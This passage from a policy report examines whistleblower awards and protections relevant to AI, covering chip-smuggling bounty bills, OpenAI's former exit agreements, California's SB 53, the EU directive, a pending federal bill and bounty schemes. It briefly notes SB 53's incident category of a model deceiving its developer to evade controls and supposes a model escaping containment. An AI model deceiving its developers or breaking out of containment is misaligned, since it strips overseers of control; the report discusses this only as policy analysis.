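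Congress had not yet released the final defence bill, which could still include a version of the programme. If it did not, supporters would have to reintroduce the Act unless the House passed it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The near-unanimous votes suggest that the Act's main problem was competition for lawmakers' time, not opposition to paying whistleblowers.

### What a $100 million shipment could earn

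Suppose a distributor sends $100 million worth of restricted servers to China without a licence. According to Grunewald, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction:

maximum penalty = 2 × $100 million = $200 million

The award is a share of what the government collects, which may be much less than the penalty it imposes.

| Amount collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
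|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The maximum penalty for this one shipment, shown in the top row, would be exceptional. It would be about seven times the median annual total of civil and criminal export penalties since fiscal 2011, which IAPS puts at $29 million.

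The case in the bottom row could be common if smugglers work through companies with few assets. Seizing the servers might not help the whistleblower either. Under the Act, the programme is supposed to reward information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of goods, but the rules on awards mention only fines. If officials intercepted the whole shipment and the distributor had no money to pay a fine, the whistleblower would apparently get nothing for stopping $100 million of smuggling.

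The formula can also reward waiting. If the distributor sends the servers in ten shipments of $10 million, someone who reports the first can earn at most 30 per cent of a $20 million penalty, or $6 million. If they wait until all ten have been sent, nine more shipments will have reached China, but the maximum penalty will be $200 million and the smallest award on it $20 million. The department can take lateness into account, but it cannot award less than 10 per cent unless it refuses to pay at all.

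### The supporters' case

The Act's sponsors, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, want to expose violations that nobody reports. *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) cites reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had made deals worth more than $100 million each. Rounds and Warner also argue that China intends to use the chips for military purposes and surveillance.

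The fullest case for the programme comes from IAPS, where Grunewald works, so his Lawfare article and the institute's brief are not independent. Both argue that the programme would probably pay for itself, since one large penalty could exceed BIS's annual budget. TSMC reportedly faced a penalty of more than $1 billion over the Huawei chips, and 30 per cent of $1 billion would be $300 million. If even a small part of that sum had persuaded an insider to report the violation, the government might have learned of it before millions of chips had left the factory.

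The government already rewards some of these reports. The Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, pays for information about money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people who know of illegal exports to report to it. But FinCEN pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a whistleblower gets nothing when BIS alone imposes a penalty. FinCEN's programme also does not cover illegal exports with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions. The Act would provide rewards in both cases.

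IAPS also cites the Singapore arrests, which followed an anonymous tip, as evidence that insiders will come forward. But the tipster may not have been an insider, and BIS had no award to offer at the time. If anything, the case shows that some people report smuggling without the payment the Act would introduce.

### Objections

The fines may be hard to collect. Grunewald considers this the most notable objection, because many violators are small foreign companies with no American assets, and penalising them may require help from a government with other priorities. He replies that many of the companies involved are large or have substantial interests in the United States, such as TSMC and Supermicro, a California server manufacturer that a short-seller accused of supplying a Russian distributor. His reply works well for employees of large suppliers, but a clerk at a reseller in Malaysia would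 probably earn an award only if the evidence also implicated a company that could pay.

The same clerk would take a greater risk. To use the Act's protection, the clerk would have to sue in an American court, which may have no power over a Malaysian employer, and reinstatement would do little for someone whose employer is a smuggling ring. An informant in China might be prosecuted there for passing company records to the American government. The Act also lets the Commerce Department share a whistleblower's identity with foreign police if it considers this necessary, with whatever assurances of confidentiality it finds appropriate. That could be dangerous where officials are close to the smugglers. Grunewald and IAPS welcome reports from abroad but do not discuss these dangers, and the Act does not help informants move to safety.

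A distributor might falsely accuse a rival of smuggling, hoping that an investigation would scare off the rival's customers. The Act requires a whistleblower to submit information under penalty of perjury only as a condition of an award, so the requirement does little to deter a competitor who does not care about the money. The department can also ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, but a ban is hard to enforce against anonymous senders. Still, BIS would lose good information if it distrusted all competitors, because they may be among the first to notice that a company is selling chips it should not have.

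BIS may also struggle to handle the reports, because it would have to assess each one within 60 days and even a small fraction of the tips that the SEC receives could overwhelm it. IAPS answers that insiders would bring better evidence than BIS usually starts with, and that a 23 per cent budget increase for 2026 would help it hire more agents. Better evidence should save some work, but BIS would still have to read the bad tips.

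More information would not help if the Commerce Department failed to act on it. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to a New York Times account summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. But the department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. An award would not have prevented that delay, because the agents already suspected Megaspeed.

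Grunewald mentions the possible remedy of letting whistleblowers sue violators themselves, as they can under the False Claims Act. They could then continue a case when officials did not. The Senate's version of the bill does not include this right.

### Why smuggling suits an award

An award programme works best when officials can establish that someone broke a rule and calculate a penalty large enough to share with the informant. Smuggling usually meets both conditions. Exporting a restricted chip to China requires a licence, and officials can check whether the exporter had one. An invoice shows what the shipment was worth, and the law bases the maximum fine on that value. Investigators can often check a tip against customs records, serial numbers or the contents of a warehouse.

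The fine also rises roughly with the harm, since a shipment of 10,000 chips costs about a hundred times as much as a shipment of 100 and adds more to China's computing power. This makes awards less likely to draw attention to lucrative cases instead of harmful ones.

Unsafe AI development, by contrast, often breaks no law, and when a developer ignores a worrying test result, there is no invoice price from which to calculate a fine.

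Export rules do not cover everything. Until the Commerce Department issued a new rule in November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. An employee who reported such a rental before then could not have earned an award, even if the information worried the government.

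## OpenAI's exit agreements and AI laws that protect without paying

Companies can also use money to keep insiders quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk. His case strengthened the call for laws to protect AI insiders. California and the European Union now have such protections and Congress is considering a federal bill, but none of these measures includes payment for reporting.

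### The threat to take back earned pay

Companies normally buy silence with their own money, but OpenAI's threat cost it nothing because the equity already belonged to the people it wanted to keep quiet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such threats work well in this industry because equity is a large part of the pay at leading AI companies. Staff can often sell it only when the company arranges a sale, so the company keeps some power over them after they leave.

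An award would have to be very large to offset a loss like Kokotajlo's. With the 30 per cent chance of success and 20 per cent share of the penalty from the earlier engineer example, the expected award would exceed $2 million only if the penalty were above about $33 million.

OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage for the reversal and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Publicity is an unreliable safeguard because someone had to risk losing their equity before there was a story to report.

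In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed, but they did not ask for awards.

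### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

A complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements became public the following month. In it, whistleblowers alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

Giving up the award can deter employees from reporting even if they are still free to do so. In the earlier formula, it reduces the whistleblower's share of the penalty, s, to zero and leaves the personal cost, C, unchanged, so someone who cares only about money would stay silent.

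SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011 along with its award programme, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet, so a company can break the rule just by writing a contract clause that restricts such communication.

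The SEC also applies the rule to clauses that take away awards. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 for exit agreements that let staff report but made them give up any award. The whistleblowers alleged similar terms at OpenAI, which was also private. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. That penalty was against a JPMorgan subsidiary, over agreements with its clients.

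The rule is less useful for warnings about AI safety, because it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon would have to connect the danger to a securities violation, for example by showing that the company had misled investors about its safety tests.

The pending federal AI bill would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure, but it would not punish a company for writing them. Sayidali and colleagues consider the lack of a penalty a serious gap. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced.

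### What protects an AI insider now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the main American protections written specifically for frontier AI. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic" risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, criticise SB 53 for limiting which kinds of event can cause the catastrophe, since nobody can list in advance every way a catastrophe could happen.

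The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. An engineer outside the safety team who finds the same danger does not get these protections, though California's general statute would still cover a report of a legal violation.

New York has a broader general law that protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to the authorities. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of legal violations, but Illinois also protects reports of such dangers.

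The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. People who reported breaches had no explicit protection until 2 August 2026, when the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive started to apply to breaches of the Act. The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason.

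The directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be committing a breach. A broad legal duty can therefore give whistleblowers some of the protection that a broad whistleblower law would. The directive is less helpful to employees in San Francisco. They can report to the AI Office, but if they were fired for it, a European court would struggle to get them reinstated.

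| | Who is protected | Dangers that break no law | Main remedies | Award for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Only catastrophic ones | Court orders against retaliation, legal costs | None |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, many contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | None |
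| EU directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Not covered | Compensation under national law | None |
| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | None |

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to illustrate the gaps in American law. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed a job the law covers and reason to fear a catastrophe. Under New York's law, the employee would have had to argue that a cyberattack on another company endangered public health or safety.

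### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI workers one national law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Senator Coons's office (2025) listed co-sponsors from both parties. According to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, it would protect workers who disclose AI violations or security lapses that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal advanced AI technology. The bill's definition of an AI violation includes breaches of federal law connected with AI and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

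Under the bill, workers could report a problem to a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. They could also sue for retaliation even if they had signed a private arbitration agreement.

A worker who sued would have to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation. A worker who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Workers would have six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten years.

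The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the bill's wording about failing to respond appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could point to any cosmetic measure as its response. This overstates the burden somewhat, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But an employee may know that a test went badly without knowing what managers did next, and removing the wording would better protect that employee.

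They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Most of the new American rules on frontier AI come from the states, but the current text would protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53 only if the same facts amounted to a federal violation or a serious danger. The bill also leaves a gap in protection for outside evaluators. A developer may let an independent organisation test a model before release without paying for the work, and the organisation's researchers are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. These researchers may be the first to notice that a company has published only its favourable results, and the company can respond by withdrawing their access.

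The bill has plenty of support but has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman supporting it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The attempt apparently failed, since Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. The Senate had used the same shortcut in May to approve awards for reports of chip smuggling.

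Like the chip bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers. This need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, though Grassley will be in the minority.

Another bill could weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic AI risks, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors. If that included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, AI workers would depend on whatever protection Congress provided instead. By December, the same legislator was reportedly working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, which would reduce this danger.

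### The case for protection without awards

Supporters of protection alone can point out that Congress has usually regulated an industry first, then protected its whistleblowers, and later offered them awards. It had regulated car safety since 1966, but did not protect car makers' employees from retaliation until 2012 or promise them awards until 2015. It had regulated securities for decades before it passed the protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and authorized the SEC's awards in 2010. On this view, lawmakers should decide what AI companies must do before paying people to report those that fail to do it.

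Awards can come before protection. The False Claims Act promised whistleblowers money in 1863 but did not protect them from retaliation until 1986. Even in 1863, though, Congress was paying for evidence of something it had already forbidden. Frontier AI has few federal rules of this kind, which is a good reason to begin with protection, but not to rule out awards once rules exist. Sayidali and colleagues complain that financial whistleblower laws always arrived after a disaster, and urge Congress to protect AI workers before one happens. If they are right, there is little reason to wait for a disaster before considering awards.

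Specialists in AI whistleblowing have concentrated on problems other than awards. Ganz and Koch's guide to good legislation recommends rules on retaliation, equity and visas, and technical expertise at the agencies that receive reports, but it does not propose awards. Ganz and Koch both also helped the EU's AI Office with its reporting channel.

Gitau and colleagues are concerned about visas. Many employees of American AI companies are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their employer, so dismissal can force them to leave the country. An award that arrives four years later would not prevent that. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government grant such a whistleblower permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The whistleblower would need to make a credible case of retaliation, but would not have to win first.

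Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to keep whistleblowers in their jobs while a case continues. They also suggest presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. California already has such a presumption.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the presumption might help. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If her objections had counted as protected reports, the presumption would have required OpenAI to produce its evidence.

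### What double back pay is worth

An obvious reply is that protection only makes up for a loss, while an award would give people a reason to take the risk.

Double back pay seems to answer this, since it is twice what the employee lost. But it may not be, if courts count only cash. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Suppose an engineer on that pay spends a year out of work:

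| Share of pay in equity | Cash pay lost | Double back pay on cash alone | Gain or loss against $557,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | $312,000 | $624,000 | +$67,000 |
| 50% | $278,500 | $557,000 | None |
| 57% | $240,000 | $479,000 | −$78,000 |

If courts counted equity as well, the engineer would receive $1.114 million in every case. Gitau and colleagues think the bill's current wording probably allows this, but there is little case law, and one recent decision held that stock options are not wages. They would name equity in the bill, while Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence expressly defining the taking back of equity as retaliation. These small changes would remove the threat that Kokotajlo faced.

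When equity is included, double back pay also compensates for the risk of losing in court. An engineer who lost $557,000 in pay and has an even chance of winning double that amount, $1.114 million, would recover $557,000 on average, exactly the lost pay. If the chance of winning is lower, the engineer should expect to lose money even with double back pay.

The reply is right that people who suffer no retaliation get nothing, however valuable their report. Freedom from punishment may be enough for someone with a strong moral motive, as most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had. But stronger protection may not get more people to speak, since Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

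Some of the proposals for stronger protection would still pay whistleblowers a great deal. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. Ganz and Koch also want fines to depend on revenue, and say the money should ideally go to the person who suffered the retaliation. At a company with $5 billion of revenue, the two ideas together could produce a payment of $50 million, more than most SEC awards. The proposals would strongly deter retaliation, but they would pay nothing to whistleblowers whose employers did not retaliate.

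### Whether wanting money costs a whistleblower protection

If lawmakers offered money, an employer might argue that a whistleblower who wanted it did not deserve protection. European human rights law gives that argument some support. Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office fired Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, after he gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference with prosecutors. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the dismissal had violated his freedom of expression.

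The judges weighed whether Guja could have reported elsewhere, how much the public needed the information, whether it was authentic, how much its disclosure harmed his employer, why he had acted and how severe the punishment was. They accepted that he had acted in good faith, but said that someone who acts out of a grudge or in the hope of gain, including money, would not deserve particularly strong protection.

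In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights kept motive among its criteria for protecting whistleblowers. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC, gave a journalist confidential tax papers about multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and the European court ruled by twelve votes to five that this violated his rights. The Luxembourg courts had accepted that he acted in good faith, so the European court did not settle how heavily a payment would count against a whistleblower. It did confirm that a disclosure can deserve protection even if the conduct it reveals is legal, which matters for AI dangers that break no law.

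The preamble to the EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, states that a person's motives should be irrelevant to whether they receive protection. Someone who reports a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office therefore does not have to prove pure intentions. But an employee who tells a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law falls outside the directive and has to rely on the principles in *Guja* and *Halet*, under which selling the story would weaken the employee's case.

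Ganz and Koch advise lawmakers to protect disclosures regardless of motive, saying that employers frequently use arguments about mixed motives to defeat valid claims. Their advice is sound for reports to officials, since a test result is no less dangerous because the person reporting it hopes to be paid. It is harder to apply to disclosures to the press, where an insider could sell confidential files to the highest bidder. Ganz and Koch would not extend protection to public disclosures in the United States, because that would be unprecedented there. In the same month, however, they joined Gitau and other colleagues in recommending that the federal bill protect such disclosures when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

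British employment law can deny protection to a worker who goes to the press for personal gain, but it does not count a reward payable under legislation as personal gain. An AI award programme would need a similar exception in any country where motive affects protection. Otherwise, an insider could lose protection by accepting the award.

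## Proposals to pay for evidence of unsafe frontier AI

No AI law yet offers whistleblowers an award, but Beri and Baker think one should. They studied their thirty cases to advise governments on setting up an AI whistleblower office, and recommend that the office pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty. They take the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent as a model, but suggest a higher share if penalties are too low for that to compensate people for risking their careers. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

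### What thirty famous cases can support

Beri and Baker drew their sample at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to work out why each whistleblower spoke out and what had made them hesitate.

Nearly all of the whistleblowers seem to have had moral motives, and at least ten also had a grudge. Money was a motive in eight cases (27 per cent), but only Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, may have acted for money alone.

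These figures are weak evidence of what an award would do, because everyone in the sample spoke up. Suppose 100 employees discover wrongdoing. Ten report it on principle, and ninety stay silent because they need their jobs. A study of the ten would find only moral motives, even if an award would have persuaded half of the ninety to report. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish separately.

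The cases are also unusually famous. Journalists are probably more likely to write about a whistleblower who lost a job or received death threats, so the sample may exaggerate how common retaliation is. Only four of the thirty whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how seldom anonymous people become well known.

Their case for awards therefore rests mainly on other evidence, such as the SEC's record and laboratory experiments. The sample is more useful for understanding what discourages people from reporting. Between 40 and 83 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and between 43 and 83 per cent had feared retaliation. An award paid as a share of a penalty does little to encourage people who expect the regulator to ignore their report, since they don't expect there to be a penalty.

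### What a share of an AI fine would be worth

California's SB 53 is an obvious law to attach an award to, but its fines are small. The penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), caps fines at $1 million per violation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to publish or submit required documents, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident or breaking their own published safety framework.

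A 30 per cent award on the maximum fine would be $300,000, while Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity. If an engineer in his position thought a report had a one-in-five chance of leading to a penalty, the expected award at that rate would exceed the equity at risk only if the penalty were above about $33 million, as calculated earlier.

California would have to prove 34 violations and win the maximum fine for each. Even if the engineer were certain to succeed and received the whole fine, one violation would bring in $1 million, half of the $2 million at risk. A programme with the SEC's threshold would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC requires sanctions above $1 million.

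California has considered larger fines. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have capped fines for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and fines for later violations at 30 per cent, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

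The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, or €15 million if that is higher. The EU pays no award, and California's bills did not offer one, so the awards in this table are hypothetical:

| Law and example | Maximum fine | Award at 30% | Average award at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
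| SB 53 before the cut, one violation | $10 million | $3 million | $600,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation, $500 million of computing power | $50 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $45 million | $9 million |

Only the last two rows exceed the $2 million that the engineer could lose. The EU's maximum fine would be enough only if the developer's turnover were above about $1.1 billion. For the $5 billion developer, about 22 per cent of the maximum would be enough. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) says the European Commission was due to start enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so it is hard to predict how close to the maximum the fines will come. Even with the maximum fine, the engineer would lose $2 million and get nothing four times out of five.

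Beri and Baker want penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, which would also make awards larger. But they warn that suddenly introducing a very generous programme might make companies resist other rules, such as audits, so they suggest expanding it gradually. Gradual expansion is sensible politically, but a programme that began with SB 53's fines would attract hardly anyone with much equity to lose, and opponents could then cite its poor results as a reason not to expand it.

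### When a company writes its own rules

Larger fines do not help when a dangerous practice is legal, because there is no penalty for a whistleblower to share. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a test before each release and managers skip it, an employee has a violation to report.

However, the developer decides much of what the framework promises. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If insiders could receive awards for reporting broken promises, developers would have another reason to promise less, for example by replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider delaying". A regulator could limit this by setting minimum commitments.

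The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or other harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of containment without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the company might have no duty to report it. In that case, an employee who revealed the breakout could not earn a share of a fine for hiding it.

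### Fixed payments from a public fund

A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any serious danger that independent experts confirm, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The Justice Department's new programme for health-care fraud tips already pays without waiting for a recovery, but its $30,000 limit is far below pay in AI. If the chance of confirmation were one in five, the payment would have to exceed $10 million to cover the engineer's possible $2 million loss. If the law fully protected the engineer's equity and the other costs came to $200,000, a payment above $1 million would be enough.

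Ten $1 million payments a year would cost 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a single developer with $5 billion in annual sales. A levy on the largest developers could therefore finance the fund without much difficulty.

Fixed payments make one kind of fraud easier because there is no penalty to outweigh the award. Two employees could create a danger, perhaps by secretly weakening a safeguard, and share the money when one of them reports it. The fund could refuse to pay anyone who helped cause the danger, and could require evidence that managers knew about it and failed to respond. Requiring this evidence would exclude some useful reports, but managers can often fix a danger without a regulator's help once they are told about it.

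Some proposals would pay outsiders. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thinks it is worth trying "safety bounties", prizes for people who find dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It estimates that ordinary bounties for software flaws attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. But the most similar AI programme produced few useful examples compared with other ways of testing models, and the organisation is not confident that safety bounties will remain beneficial as AI improves. Outsiders also need access to a model to test it, so they could not discover that a company had hidden a bad result involving a model it used only internally.

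### Replacing lost equity

Ganz and Koch recommend explicit protection for equity, which would reduce the cost of reporting instead of increasing the award. If the engineer could be sure of recovering all the equity and had other costs of $200,000, the break-even penalty would fall from $33 million to $3.3 million, still more than three times SB 53's maximum. A single maximum fine under SB 53 would be enough only if the other costs were below $60,000.

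An employee's shares can also lose value without any retaliation. If a serious warning halves the company's valuation, an employee with $2 million of shares loses $1 million. Rules against retaliation do not remove this financial reason to stay silent.

A public fund could guarantee the value the shares had before the report. But it might then have to compensate the employee for a fall in value unrelated to the report, and shares in a private company have no daily market price. Forcing the company to buy the shares at their last agreed price would be simpler, but it would identify the whistleblower.

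### California's privacy award bill

In February 2026 California Assembly member Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, a bill to offer awards to people, including technology workers, who report violations of the state's consumer privacy law. CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy regulator, sponsored the bill because it wanted awards to encourage people to speak and rules against retaliation to protect them afterwards. The agency was already receiving about 150 consumer complaints a week, but hoped to hear from more senior and technically skilled people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026).

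According to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026), the bill offered whistleblowers 15 to 33 per cent of the fines or settlement money collected. They could stay anonymous at first by reporting through a lawyer, and needed one to receive an award. As under the False Claims Act, that requirement could have kept out weak cases, but also small ones. A lawyer taking a third of a $300,000 award under SB 53 would earn $100,000 if the case succeeded. With a one-in-five chance of success, the lawyer would earn $20,000 on average, which may not cover the work.

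AB 2021 never left its first committee. Yuan (2026) reported in *California’s privacy-focused whistleblower bill stalled this year* that by 1 May CalPrivacy thought the bill was unlikely to proceed that year. By July it was no longer on the list of sponsored bills that Mahoney (2026), the agency's deputy director, presented to the board in *Legislative Update & Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*. The deadline for passing bills was 31 August, and a September copy of LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) still showed the bill in committee. Supporters would apparently have to start again with a new bill.

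LegiScan listed no action after the bill's referral to committees in March, so legislators do not seem to have voted on awards. The bill's failure is weak evidence that they oppose them. The bill could have rewarded an employee who revealed that an AI company was misusing personal data, but not one who revealed that the company had hidden a dangerous test result.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more radical system called fine-insured bounties. The law sets a fine for a specified offence, whoever proves the offence collects a bounty out of the fine, and insurance covers those who might have to pay the fine. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, proposes a narrow version to deter technological research that could lead to human extinction.

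Suppose a lab insures itself against a $50 million fine, and the insurer estimates a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will prove an offence. The insurer has to charge at least $5 million a year to avoid losing money. It might offer a lower price if the lab lets it inspect test results and security. A private company would then have both access to the lab and a financial reason to look for danger, which few regulators have today.

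Like any award below the penalty, such a bounty lets a lab save money by paying a potential informant more to stay silent. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a lab that faces a $50 million fine for a secret training run and offers $15 million to someone who could claim only $10 million by reporting it. If the bounty were the full $50 million, the lab could not save money by outbidding it, but it could ask a friend to claim the bounty and return the money, so the fine would cost it nothing. If an insurer had paid the fine, the lab would make a profit.

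According to the website, claimants get nothing without a conviction, which should discourage baseless accusations. The site also raises the concern that large fines for poorly defined offences would frighten researchers away from legitimate work, including AI safety research. This is a serious problem because experts disagree about which research is dangerous enough to ban.

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* tries to set a lower bound on the harm of risking human extinction. Even modest assumptions can produce enormous fines. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, research that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction does $800 billion in expected harm. No insurer could cover a fine of that size, and without insurance the scheme would lose its private inspectors. For offenders who cannot pay, Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an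 extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes prison, which may deter researchers but would not fund a bounty.

### Exposing breaches of international agreements

Beri and Baker also suggest an international programme to help enforce proposed agreements between countries on AI. A government that secretly broke a limit on AI development could overtake rivals that obeyed it. If one of its own scientists might expose the project, cheating would be less attractive.

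A percentage award would be hard to run because no court can easily collect a fine from a powerful state. The countries in the agreement would probably have to pay a fixed sum from a common fund. Money might matter less to the informant than a way to escape, since the government they exposed could treat them as a spy. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for whistleblowers who face violence, and S visas, which the United States gives to some foreign informants, but neither would necessarily help relatives who stayed behind.

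False reports would be more dangerous here than in fraud cases. A government that wanted to leave an agreement could send a false defector to accuse its rival of cheating. Inspectors would need to confirm a report before anyone paid for it, but a country that was cheating would want to keep them out. The programme would therefore work best alongside an agreement that already gave inspectors access.

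### Leaked secrets and missing records

Unlike a Swiss bank's customer list, which was valuable evidence but not dangerous in itself, model weights can be dangerous. They are the numbers a model learns during training, and someone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A large award might tempt an employee to copy the weights as proof, and hackers could steal that copy if the employee was careless.

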